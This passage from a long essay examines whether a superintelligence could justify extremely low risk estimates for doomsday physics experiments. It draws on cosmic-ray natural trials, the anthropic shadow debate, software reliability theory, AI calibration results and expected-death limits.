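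But in the same example, each additional term requires 10,000 times more accuracy to detect. The φ⁸ term would take about one part in 10 million, and a φ¹⁰ term with a coefficient of 1 would take one part in 100 billion. Near the cutoff, all the additional terms may matter. Precise measurements at low energies can therefore make particular dangerous theories less likely, but they cannot by themselves establish what happens near the cutoff.

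Raising the energy gradually and watching for signs of trouble isn't enough either. This would work if the danger built up slowly, but if a single bubble of the new vacuum is fatal, the first clear sign might be the disaster itself. For an experiment far above the cutoff, with no natural precedent and no detectable traces at lower energies, a superintelligence might find every dangerous theory that takes only ten extra bits and still have no evidence against some of them. The ledger's figure of one in a thousand for theory errors could then be about right, even for a perfect reasoner.

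## How likely disaster is if the argument fails, and what nature's own trials show

Even if a superintelligence has the wrong theory, its experiment may be harmless, so the floor also depends on P(X given not-A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. This has been one in a thousand in every ledger so far. If it were tiny, doubts about unknown physics would matter much less.

### Reasons to expect no disaster

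A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, as wrong proofs of true theorems do. If an engineer finds a mistake in the calculation showing that a bridge will stand, the bridge usually stands anyway.

A disaster also requires several unlikely things to be true together. Jaffe and colleagues listed four conditions for a strangelet disaster at RHIC. Strange matter has to be stable in bulk, very small pieces have to last long enough to reach other matter, the stable form has to have a negative charge, and a collision has to be able to make a piece. If a flaw in the safety argument left each condition with one chance in ten, and the conditions were independent, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000. Even if all four were met, the strangelet might stop growing, for example if it reached a stable form with a positive charge or if the energy it released broke it apart.

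However, the conditions are not independent. Models of strange matter contain a number called the bag constant, which helps set the matter's energy. Physicists have to choose a lower value than usual to make strange matter stable, and an even lower one to make it negatively charged as well. Evidence that the usual value is much too high would therefore make both stability and negative charge more likely. If those two conditions always held or failed together, the chance of all four holding would be one in 1,000.

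A third reason for optimism is that most errors in a theory have nothing to do with catastrophe. Newton's theory of gravity was wrong about Mercury's orbit, for example, but the error was harmless. Without a known mechanism for disaster, there is no reason to single out disaster from the other surprises an experiment might produce. This argument works well for dropping a pencil but less well for vacuum decay, where physicists already know a possible mechanism.

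Ord and colleagues replied that a low value for P(X given not-A) needs its own argument. They supposed that the LHC would be acceptable if it caused no more than 1,000 expected deaths. For a disaster that would kill 6.5 billion people, that limit is a risk of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety report had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X given not-A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it "overly bold" to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument. General optimism about flawed arguments probably does not justify it, but evidence from nature might.

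### Collisions that nature has already made

A natural trial is an event in nature that reproduces the conditions of a proposed experiment. If cosmic rays have already made the same collisions as a collider without causing a disaster, an unknown law could make the collider dangerous only if it left the natural collisions harmless. This is useful evidence of safety even for someone who doesn't know what the law is.

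To compare the two, physicists have to allow for the motion of the particles. The LHC's protons meet head-on with an energy of 7 TeV each, so all 14 TeV is available for making new particles. When a cosmic ray hits a proton that is almost at rest, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. If the cosmic ray has energy E, and m is the energy equivalent of the proton's mass, the available energy is about:

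√(2Em)

With E = 10⁸ GeV and m = 0.94 GeV, this is about 14,000 GeV, or 14 TeV. A cosmic ray therefore needs about 14,000 times the energy of one of the LHC's protons to make an equivalent collision.

Such cosmic rays are rare, but the Earth is large and old. Ellis and colleagues calculated that more than 3 × 10²² of them have hit it since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected at each of the LHC's two main detectors, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the surface area, has undergone about a billion, and all the stars in the visible universe together about 10³¹. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) separately gives similar figures of 6 × 10²² collisions on the Earth and 7 × 10²⁶ on the Sun over four billion years.

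By the rule of three, 100,000 harmless programmes limit the risk from one more to about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and a billion limit it to 3 × 10⁻⁹. All 10³¹ would limit it to 3 × 10⁻³¹, but only if we knew that none of them caused a disaster. Astronomers have not checked 10²² stars one by one, so they might have missed a few that collapsed into black holes. But we can rule out vacuum decay anywhere in our past light cone, the region from which light has had time to reach us, because the bubble would have reached us too.

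Piet Hut and Martin Rees got a strong limit on vacuum decay in 1983 by considering head-on collisions between two cosmic rays, which waste much less energy than collisions with matter at rest. In *Vacuum Stability*, Hut recalls that they found plenty of such collisions in our past light cone with energies up to 10¹¹ GeV, millions of times the LHC's. He extended the analysis to heavy nuclei in 1984, and the RHIC panel later used an updated version for its limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

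The natural record is much shorter at the highest energies. Hut and Rees estimated that only about 100,000 collisions had reached 10¹¹ GeV. By the rule of three, this limits the risk to 3 × 10⁻⁵ per collision, which is too weak a limit to show that a machine making a million such collisions would be safe. Strumia argues that the true number is probably far higher, because cosmic rays are crowded together where they are accelerated. The increase could range from a factor of a million, if the source is the size of a galaxy, to a factor of 10⁵⁹, if it is a newly formed neutron star with an extreme magnetic field. Nobody has yet identified the source, so a cautious reasoner could not rely on the higher figures.

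### Where the comparison breaks down

Natural and artificial collisions of the same energy can leave their products moving at very different speeds, so strangelets made on the Moon might break up when those made at RHIC would not. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a strangelet would be a million times less likely to survive on the Moon. They then calculated how much the Moon's survival shows about RHIC, depending on which natural collisions are similar enough to count. "Gold" here means any nucleus with more than 70 protons, and the lower energy is that of an older Brookhaven accelerator.

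| Natural collisions that count | Number on the Moon in 5 billion years | Limit on the risk from RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron hitting iron, lower energy | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| "Gold" hitting iron, lower energy | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron hitting iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| "Gold" hitting iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | none |

The limits were weaker when they relied on natural collisions more like those at RHIC. The panel preferred the lowest figure because theory suggested that strangelets were more likely to form at lower energies and that iron was a reasonable substitute for gold. If the theory was wrong, both assumptions were in doubt. Kent pointed out that all the lunar limits would fail if only collisions of gold with gold could make dangerous strangelets. He also argued that no limit can come from data alone. To believe a limit of 2 × 10⁻¹¹, someone would have to think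 the chance that its assumptions are wrong is no higher than that. The evidence from nature therefore depends on a safety argument that could also be flawed.

Different natural trials have different weaknesses. Dar and colleagues' supernova argument works even if every strangelet on the Moon breaks up. It fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star, but they would still have lived long enough to convert the Moon. For both arguments to fail, strangelets would need an unusual range of speeds and a lifetime in the right range, or some other pair of properties that defeated both. The panel found such combinations contrived, but admitted that under worst-case assumptions, observation alone gave no completely satisfactory limit.

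Black holes raise the same problem of speed, so Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars. Speed hardly matters for vacuum decay, because a bubble from a moving collision would be just as destructive.

Natural trials help least with experiments that use many particles at once. Strumia's calculations imply that at about 10¹⁰ GeV, each extra particle makes a natural collision at least 10⁴⁵ times rarer. Collisions of three particles may have happened in nature if the sources of cosmic rays are very small, but there is no natural record for collisions of 1,000 particles or for Strumia's electron beams.

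A law that made an ordinary two-particle collision dangerous in a machine but harmless in space would need an extra clause, so the previous section's reasoning about simplicity counts against it. A law that made 1,000 coordinated particles dangerous would need no such clause, because the difference between two particles and 1,000 may matter in the physics itself. The natural record therefore makes P(X given not-A) very small for the two-particle machine, even if the theory is wrong, but leaves it almost unchanged for the coordinated beams.

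### Are survivors just lucky?

All these arguments use the survival of something as evidence, and for vacuum decay it is our own survival. This may create an observer selection effect, since nobody could observe that their part of the universe had already been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that our survival therefore doesn't seem to rule out even a very high rate of disaster. If vacuum decay typically sterilized a region of space every 10,000 years, all observers would live in the few regions that had escaped, and they would find no record of a disaster, just as we do.

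For disasters that destroy planets or stars, Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that did not depend on the Earth's survival. None of the Sun's other planets has become a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. This evidence is weakened only if whatever destroyed those bodies would have destroyed the Earth too. Vacuum decay would, because the bubble it creates would reach us almost as soon as its light.

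They therefore used the date when the Earth formed, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose decay strikes any given region at random, on average once every τ billion years. The chance that a region survives for t billion years is:

e^(−t/τ)

If τ is 1, a region is about 55 times more likely to survive for 5 billion years than for 9 billion. Most observers would then live on planets that formed early, and the Earth would be an exception. If τ is 10, the ratio is only about 1.5, and a planet that formed as late as the Earth is unsurprising. Tegmark and Bostrom used an estimate of when habitable planets formed to rule out values of τ below 2.5 with 95% confidence and below 1.1 with 99.9% confidence.

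The first version of Tegmark and Bostrom's argument also covered disasters other than vacuum decay. Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, showed that this was a mistake. A strangelet can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate after they form, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers, so we can't infer the rate from the Earth's formation date. But vacuum decay can destroy the place where a planet would have formed. In their extended version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date only for vacuum decay.

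They derived a limit of 10⁻¹² per year on the risk from accelerators from their result, by assuming that natural events are at least a thousand times more common than artificial ones. Kent objected that the RHIC panel's most cautious assumptions justified a factor of only ten. For vacuum decay, however, even a thousand is far too cautious. If τ is at least 2.5 billion years, we should expect no more than about 5.5 decays in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. Dividing by the panel's count of 10⁴⁷ natural collisions gives at most 5.5 × 10⁻⁴⁷ per collision, or about 10⁻³⁵ for everything RHIC would do. This limit is only about five times weaker than the panel's, which ignored the selection effect.

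### The case against the anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom used the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could survive to observe, and argued that this shadow makes people underestimate the risk of extinction. Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence.

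In the example Thomas examines, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and each eruption has a 90% chance of ending life. The chance of an eruption that people survive is 5% per period, and the chance that people survive the period, with or without an eruption, is 55%. Survivors should therefore expect to find eruptions in only 5/55, or one in 11, of past periods. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high, which seems to show that the historical record is misleading.

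Thomas replies that this calculation leaves out the evidence from survival. Life would survive 100 periods with a probability of about 10⁻²⁶ if the chance of an eruption were 50% per period, and about 2 × 10⁻⁴ if it were one in 11. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of about 10²², which exactly cancels the apparent bias. People who find eruptions in one period in 11 should conclude that the chance is about one in 11.

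To test this, Thomas imagines a Martian called Jill who studies the Earth's history. No eruption on Earth could have prevented Jill from existing, so for her the long survival of life on Earth is ordinary evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. An Earthling with the same records has the same evidence, except for knowing "I am the Earthling" instead of "I am the Martian", and Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of how dangerous the volcano is.

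*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on a forum about effective altruism, replaces extinction with a permanent change in the colour of the sky. People who still see a blue sky can count it as evidence that the change is rare, and the post argues that survivors should likewise count their survival as evidence that extinction is rare.

The main difficulty is that philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Some think people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers who exist, which can make the number of observers matter. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* applies this rule to worlds where civilization has a 1% chance of surviving a nuclear danger and worlds where it has a 90% chance. If both kinds were equally likely beforehand, survival makes the safer kind 90 times as likely as the other, just as it would in ordinary reasoning. More recently,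 Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argued in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* for using all the evidence a reasoner has, though they apply this to life on other planets and not to disasters.

Thomas's own solution relies on a principle about when people should match their credences to known chances, which he defended in an earlier paper, *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021). He expects some philosophers to dispute the principle, but his position is more convincing than theirs. A theory on which the vacuum decays every 10,000 years gives our region a chance of about e^(−1,370,000) of lasting until now, and it would be strange if such a bad prediction did not count against it.

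Thomas's method, applied to vacuum decay, gives a τ of at least 4.5 billion years, compared with Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion. That allows about three decays since the Big Bang instead of 5.5, and lowers the limit for RHIC from about 10⁻³⁵ to 6 × 10⁻³⁶, the same limit the rule of three gives. The two limits differ by less than a factor of two, so a superintelligence that could not settle the dispute could use the weaker one and lose almost nothing. It would have much more reason to worry about whether the natural collisions were similar enough to those in its experiment.

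### Making new evidence

If the right trials have not occurred in nature, a superintelligence might try to run its own, but repeating the dangerous experiment on a smaller scale is a poor way to do this. Searches at earlier accelerators had shown that fewer than about one in a billion collisions make a detectable strangelet. RHIC was going to make 200 billion collisions, so it could have produced up to about 200 strangelets without contradicting those searches. Showing by trial alone that one run of a machine has less than a one in a million chance of disaster would take about three million harmless runs, each of which would carry the risk being tested.

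Small steps are more useful for testing the theory behind a safety argument. The RHIC panel assumed that iron collisions were a good model for gold ones. RHIC later collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and Ellis and colleagues reported that the same model, which treats a collision as a hot furnace, described the particles from both copper and gold. The particles' speeds were also at least as widely spread as the panel had assumed, which strengthened the lunar argument. Ellis and colleagues expected the first thousand heavy-ion collisions at the LHC to test the furnace model again, long before the full programme ended. Ord and colleagues suggested that if a theory predicts both small and large accidents, people can test it by checking whether the small ones happen as often as predicted.

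These tests worked because the furnace model makes predictions about harmless particles. They would be less helpful for a danger that gives no warning.

Laboratory analogues, which are harmless systems that obey similar equations, avoid the danger altogether. In a fizzy drink, for example, a small bubble of gas redissolves and a large one grows. The forum essay *Destroying the universe* notes that the bubbles tend to form on the sides of the bottle, because the surface already provides part of the bubble's boundary. Some physicists think tiny black holes might help vacuum bubbles form in a similar way. A more precise analogue, perhaps made of very cold atoms, could reveal mistakes in the methods for calculating how bubbles form. This would reduce calculation and model errors but not theory errors, because the analogue could not show that the Higgs field obeys the same equations at untested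 energies.

A superintelligence could also search for natural trials that people have missed. *Destroying the universe* suggests that finding a single tiny black hole evaporating in space would rule out the idea that such holes trigger vacuum decay, because the hole would pass through the most dangerous sizes as it shrank. Astronomers have not found one. The early universe might have been an even better trial, since physicists generally assume it was once extremely hot. But there is direct evidence only for temperatures up to a few thousandths of a GeV, trillions of times below the barrier in the Higgs field. Finding traces of a much hotter period would show that the vacuum had survived it.

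Finally, the superintelligence could change the experiment to match the evidence. If the worry was that a collider would leave its products almost at rest, it could fire a beam at a stationary target instead, so that the products flew away as fast as those from cosmic rays. To match the LHC's collisions, the beam's particles would need 14,000 times the energy of the LHC's, as cosmic rays do. That is far beyond human engineers, but a superintelligence might find it worth the effort to gain billions of years of safety evidence. It could not make such a change if the experiment's purpose was to create something that has never existed in nature.

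### A refined ledger

Theory errors are probably more likely than the other kinds to lead to disaster. If someone misplaces a decimal point, the assumed laws of physics can still be right, and other safety arguments based on them still work. If the laws are wrong, many of those arguments may fail together, and the error is most likely to matter in conditions that nature has not tested.

Suppose a theory error has a 2 × 10⁻³ chance of leading to disaster, and each of the other errors has a 5 × 10⁻⁴ chance. The last column shows what happens if a superintelligence removes all calculation and model errors.

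| Kind of error | Chance of the error | Chance of disaster if it occurs | Contribution to the floor | After removing ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |
| Model | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |
| Theory | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Any of them | about 3 × 10⁻³ | about 10⁻³ | about 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The original floor is still about three in a million. Removing the ordinary errors makes the argument three times less likely to be flawed, but the floor falls only by a third, to about two in a million, because the dangerous flaws remain. P(X given not-A) has doubled from 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁻³. Someone who kept using the old average would put the new floor at one in a million, half its correct value. A superintelligence therefore has to re-estimate P(X given not-A) whenever it removes a type of error.

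These figures are illustrative. If nature had already repeated an experiment many times, and that record ruled out all but a millionth of the dangerous possibilities, the contribution from theory errors would fall from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻¹². For 1,000 particles colliding in step, that contribution would stay at 2 × 10⁻⁶.

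## Whether a reasoner can know its own error rate

The error rates in the ledgers are all assumptions. A superintelligence would have to supply its own, and it might claim that only one in 10²⁰ of its safety arguments is wrong. That claim could be true even if the superintelligence had no good reason to believe it, just as a student can answer every exam question correctly without knowing they have done so. But P(not-A) is a credence, so anyone deciding whether to run the experiment needs grounds for believing the error rate they use.

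### What a track record can show

The most direct evidence of a reasoner's error rate would be a record of its past arguments. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 10⁻²⁰ would take about 3 × 10²⁰ comparable arguments without a failure, and producing them at a billion a second would take about 9,500 years. Someone would also have to check each argument, and if the checking method had the same blind spot as the arguments, it would miss the resulting errors, however common they were.

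Aircraft engineers face a milder version of this problem. A commonly quoted standard for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years. Bev Littlewood, a reliability researcher they quote, wrote that even if a system had become this reliable, "we could not assure ourselves of that achievement in an acceptable time".

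Fast testing can help when a program is rarely used. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. A superintelligence would also write few doomsday safety arguments and could quickly practise on many more. But Butler and Finelli's program can fail on about seven inputs in 100 million and still meet its target, a far easier standard than 10⁻²⁰.

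Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for a certain time without failing, should give even odds that it will run for as long again. They would therefore need to test it for a billion hours before giving even odds that it will run for another billion without failing. Anyone who tests it for 1,000 hours and then gives even odds that it will run for a million must have more or less believed that before the test.

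Correcting mistakes improves reliability less and less. *Advancing Certainty* compares learning from past errors to debugging, and Littlewood and Strigini give figures for real debugging. Between the 40th and 130th failures of a military-style command and control system, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A superintelligence that corrected every mistake it noticed might also be left with mistakes that appear only in unusual conditions, such as those of a new experiment.

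### Which arguments are comparable?

Suppose a method of building software has worked on all n occasions when people have used it. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who began with no opinion should put the chance that it works next time at:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After 100 successes, the estimated chance that the next project succeeds is 101/102, so the chance of failure is still about 1%. This estimate assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure the similarity. They asked, for example, whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building the electronic controls that fly the aircraft.

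It is just as hard to say whether an argument about 1,000 Higgs particles colliding in step is similar to an argument about two. A superintelligence could test itself on trillions of calculations with known answers, but this would mostly measure its rate of calculation errors in familiar physics. To estimate its rate of theory errors, it would need cases in which a reasoner predicted what would happen in untested conditions and somebody then tested the prediction.

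A superintelligence could create some test cases by training new minds on only the evidence available in, say, 1890, and asking them to predict the results of later experiments. Suppose the history of physics supplied 300 good tests and the minds passed them all. By the rule of three, their error rate would probably be below 1%. This would be valuable evidence, but supporting a claim of 10⁻²⁰ would require a limit 18 orders of magnitude lower.

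### Arguing that a system is perfect

Engineers can sometimes avoid estimating a tiny failure rate by arguing that a simple system has no design faults. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that a fault-free program will never fail, however long it runs. If a program will be used 10,000 times, a 90% chance of no failures requires a failure rate of about one in 100,000 per use. A 90% chance that the program is fault-free gives at least the same assurance.

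To assess a doomsday experiment, a reasoner needs a credence that the laws of nature make a disaster impossible, rather than a failure rate per run. If the laws do rule it out, the experiment is safe however often anyone runs it. The reasoner still has to justify its credence.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how to assess the reliability of a "possibly perfect" system combined with an ordinary one. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two safety systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software, while the backup is hard-wired and much simpler. Experts could not agree that the software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Regulators eventually accepted a figure of one in 1,000, partly because the backup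 could support a stronger claim.

Let p_A be the chance that the complex system, A, fails when needed, and p_B the chance that the simple system, B, has any dangerous fault. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that a faulty B fails whenever A does. Then:

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two programs is usually wrong, because programs tend to fail on the same hard cases. Multiplying works here because whether B is perfect does not depend on the case. If p_A and p_B are known, learning that A failed on a particular occasion does not change the probability that B has a fault.

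In practice, people have to estimate both numbers, and one misunderstanding could make both estimates too low. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for the chance of a problem common to both systems, and assume that such a problem would always cause failure. If P_A and P_B are the estimates, the result is approximately:

P(failure) ≤ C + P_A × P_B

In Littlewood and Rushby's example, C is 10⁻⁵, P_A is 10⁻³ and P_B is 10⁻², so the limit, C + P_A × P_B, is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴ each would cut their product to 10⁻⁸, but C would keep the total just above 10⁻⁵. British assessors often refuse to accept any claim below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, which Littlewood and Rushby interpret as an allowance for doubts that never go away.

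They also describe how such a problem nearly caused an air disaster. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft relied on whichever of its two fuel computers seemed healthier, but that one could not send commands to the pumps. An independent monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning computer discarded its alerts unless both fuel computers had failed. The fuel control and the alarm both failed because they depended on the same faulty criterion for whether a computer was healthy.

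For Strumia's electron beams, A might be equipment that shuts off the beams if the Higgs field grows too strong, and B might be a machine-checked proof that the beams cannot reach the danger point. Both would depend on the same theory of the Higgs field, so the chance that the theory is wrong would be part of C. Making A and B more reliable would not reduce that chance.

### Strong claims held with ordinary confidence

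A reasoner may be fairly confident of a very low failure rate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, calculated how much such a claim is worth. Suppose an expert has a doubt of x that the chance of failure is below y, and will say nothing more. In the worst case, the chance of failure is y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong, which gives a total of:

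y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

This is the formula for the risk of a doomsday experiment with P(X given not-A) set to 1. If a superintelligence is 99.9% confident that the risk is below 10⁻²⁰, its statement alone supports only an upper limit of about one in a thousand on that risk.

Successful trials can quickly lower the upper limit on a program's chance of failure. If an expert is 99% sure that a program fails less than once in 2,000 runs, the limit starts at about 1%. After 50 successes it falls to 0.057%, because the successes make it very unlikely that the program fails most of the time. But it can never fall below one in 2,000, or 0.05%, unless the expert also thinks the program might be perfect. If the expert were 90% sure that it was perfect, 1,000 successes would lower the limit to about one in 31,000. For a doomsday experiment, the successes would have to come from nature or from runs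 that had already taken the risk.

A reasoner can easily choose assumptions that only look cautious. Strigini and Povyakalo consider someone who assumes that any faulty program will fail almost every time. Under this seemingly pessimistic assumption, a single success makes the program almost certainly fault-free. Similarly, a superintelligence that expected its mistakes to be obvious might take a few successes as proof that it had made none.

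*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) avoids this by taking the worst result from any starting opinion that fits what an assessor is willing to state. Salako and Muhammad stress that the worst starting opinion for one claim may not be the worst for another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) also allows for doubt about whether the tests are independent, and even small departures from independence can matter a lot. A superintelligence could use these methods to avoid overstating its evidence, but they would not give it more evidence.

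### Do the doubts add up to something small?

Suppose the superintelligence finds an argument that its error rate is 10⁻²⁰. As Ord and colleagues noted, no argument can fully allow for its own flaws, so this one needs checking too. Say the superintelligence thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that its self-assessment is wrong, and that its error rate would then be one in 100. The chance that its safety argument is flawed is:

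P(not-A) = 10⁻²⁰ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The claimed error rate now makes almost no difference to the result. Of course, the figure of one in 1,000 might be wrong as well, as might any argument for it. If each further level of doubt adds a tenth as much as the level before, the total is:

10⁻⁵ × (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

If the first level of doubt adds 10⁻⁵ and each later level adds half as much as the one before, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵. An endless series of doubts can therefore add up to a small number, but never to less than its largest term. To justify a P(not-A) of about 10⁻²⁰, the superintelligence would need a doubt of about 10⁻²⁰ or less at every level.

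The doubts at successive levels might not shrink fast enough to have a finite total. If the first level added 10⁻⁵, the next a half of that, the next a third, and so on, the sum would eventually pass 1 and put no limit on the probability of error. Higher levels can also be less certain than lower ones. A computer can check a calculation about the Higgs field, but the claim that similar calculations fail once in 10²⁰ times depends on someone's judgement about which calculations are similar.

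A superintelligence could include every doubt it could think of in a single credence and stop when more reflection no longer changed it, so it would not have to work through infinitely many levels of doubt. That is a sensible place to stop, but the credence could still be badly wrong, as Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was.

### Can extreme confidence be justified?

In *Infinite Certainty*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a test for extreme confidence. Someone who is 99.99% sure of a statement is claiming that they could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. People usually fail much easier versions of this test. When they say they are 99% sure, they are right less than 99% of the time.

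Yudkowsky's companion essay, *0 and 1 Are Not Probabilities*, argues that no amount of evidence justifies complete certainty. Evidence that is ten times more likely if a claim is true than if it is false multiplies the claim's odds by ten, whether they start at 10 to 1 or at 10¹⁹ to 1. A probability of 1 means infinite odds, which no finite number of such steps can reach.

By the same arithmetic, starting from even odds, seven independent pieces of evidence that each favour safety by 1,000 to 1 would bring the probability that the experiment is unsafe below 10⁻²⁰. But it is hard to find seven that would not all be misleading if one unknown law were true.

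*Advancing Certainty* accepts that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ may be too low to believe, but argues that anyone who rejects it needs better reasons than those for believing the calculation. Human carelessness is not a good enough reason to doubt a superintelligence's calculation. A person who tried to identify 10,000 prime numbers would eventually include 51 by mistake, although it is 3 × 17, but a machine would not necessarily do so. For untested physics, the better reason for doubt is that the evidence may not rule out dangerous laws.

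Lotteries show that very small probabilities can be justified. In a comment on *Advancing Certainty*, a reader asks whether anyone could make a million statements like "I will not win the lottery" without being wrong once. If each ticket has one chance in 100 million of winning, they almost certainly could, since the chance of even one error is about 1%. Ord and colleagues agree, and cite Yudkowsky's point that nobody could run lotteries if they couldn't predict probabilities below one in a million.

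The lottery figure comes from counting. If there are 100 million tickets and exactly one wins, someone who predicts of each ticket that it will lose will be wrong once. Some calculations in physics also rely on counting. If each of 100 gas molecules is equally likely to be in either half of a box, the chance that all of them are in the left half is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. But the calculation assumes that the molecules move independently, and counting arrangements cannot show that they do. Nor can counting give the chance that the laws of nature make an experiment dangerous, because nobody has a complete list of equally likely laws to count from.

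### How well AI models judge their own confidence

A reasoner is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 90% of the statements it gives a 90% probability should be true. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult academic questions released in early 2025, tested the calibration of AI models by asking them to state their confidence in each answer. Most of their answers were wrong, but the models were usually confident, and their stated confidence typically differed from their accuracy by more than 70 percentage points.

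This was a harsh test, because the researchers kept only questions that leading models got wrong, and those models are now old. The result therefore doesn't show that models are so badly calibrated on ordinary questions. But even a perfect score would tell us little about extreme confidence. If a model answered all 2,500 questions on the exam correctly and with near certainty, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its error rate of only about one in 800. Testing a claimed error rate of one in a million would take about three million questions and an answer key reliable enough to reveal any mistakes.

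### What logical induction proves

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a way for a computer to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. The method treats the probabilities as market prices, set so that no trader using an efficient computer program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Over time, the probability of every provable statement approaches 1, and that of every disprovable statement approaches 0.

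Some statements are neither provable nor disprovable from the axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited time, the probability of such a statement does not approach 0 or 1. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes out the statement, its limiting probability is at least:

c × 2⁻ᴷ

Here c is a positive constant that depends on the reasoner but not on the statement. The probability also stays below 1 by the same amount. This kind of reasoner therefore cannot become completely certain about an undecided statement, however long it thinks.

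This minimum resembles the one that a preference for simple laws sets on the probability of dangerous laws, and it can be just as low, or lower if c is small. The theorem also does not give the reasoner's error rate. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that their method becomes well calibrated in a certain sense over an infinite sequence of statements, but this result does not show how reliable the method is about a particular statement on a particular day.

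For a physical claim, the result depends on the reasoner's axioms. Suppose someone writes "this machine will trigger vacuum decay" in formal language. If the axioms do not settle the question, the probability the reasoner assigns to the claim stays above the limit. But if the axioms include the Standard Model and a full description of the machine, and together they rule out decay, that probability will approach zero, even if the Standard Model is wrong.

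## How low the risk would have to be

If a superintelligence cannot justify a risk estimate as low as 10⁻²⁰, it may not need one that low. How low the risk has to be depends on how much loss people would accept, and for what benefit. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone might be too high, even though nobody would worry about the same chance of breaking a window.

### A limit on expected deaths

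Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, gives a general rule: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Ord and colleagues had earlier put a similar idea into an inequality. The expected deaths from a risk are the number of people it would kill times its probability. If l is the highest number of expected deaths that people would accept, and 6.5 billion people are alive, then:

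6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X) ≤ l

P(X) cannot be lower than the flawed-argument floor, so the floor has to satisfy:

P(X given not-A) × P(not-A) ≤ l / (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × l

With the limit l set at 1,000 expected deaths, Ord and colleagues require the floor to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If P(not-A) is 10⁻⁴, which they thought was generous to the LHC's safety report, P(X given not-A) must be below 0.15%. If P(not-A) is 10⁻³, it must be below 0.015%. In the refined ledger, the floor was still 2 × 10⁻⁶ after a superintelligence had removed every calculation and model error. That comes to 13,000 expected deaths, 13 times the limit.

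Risk-averse people can accept this inequality too. They think a small chance of a huge loss is worse than its expected value suggests, so if anything they would want a stricter limit.

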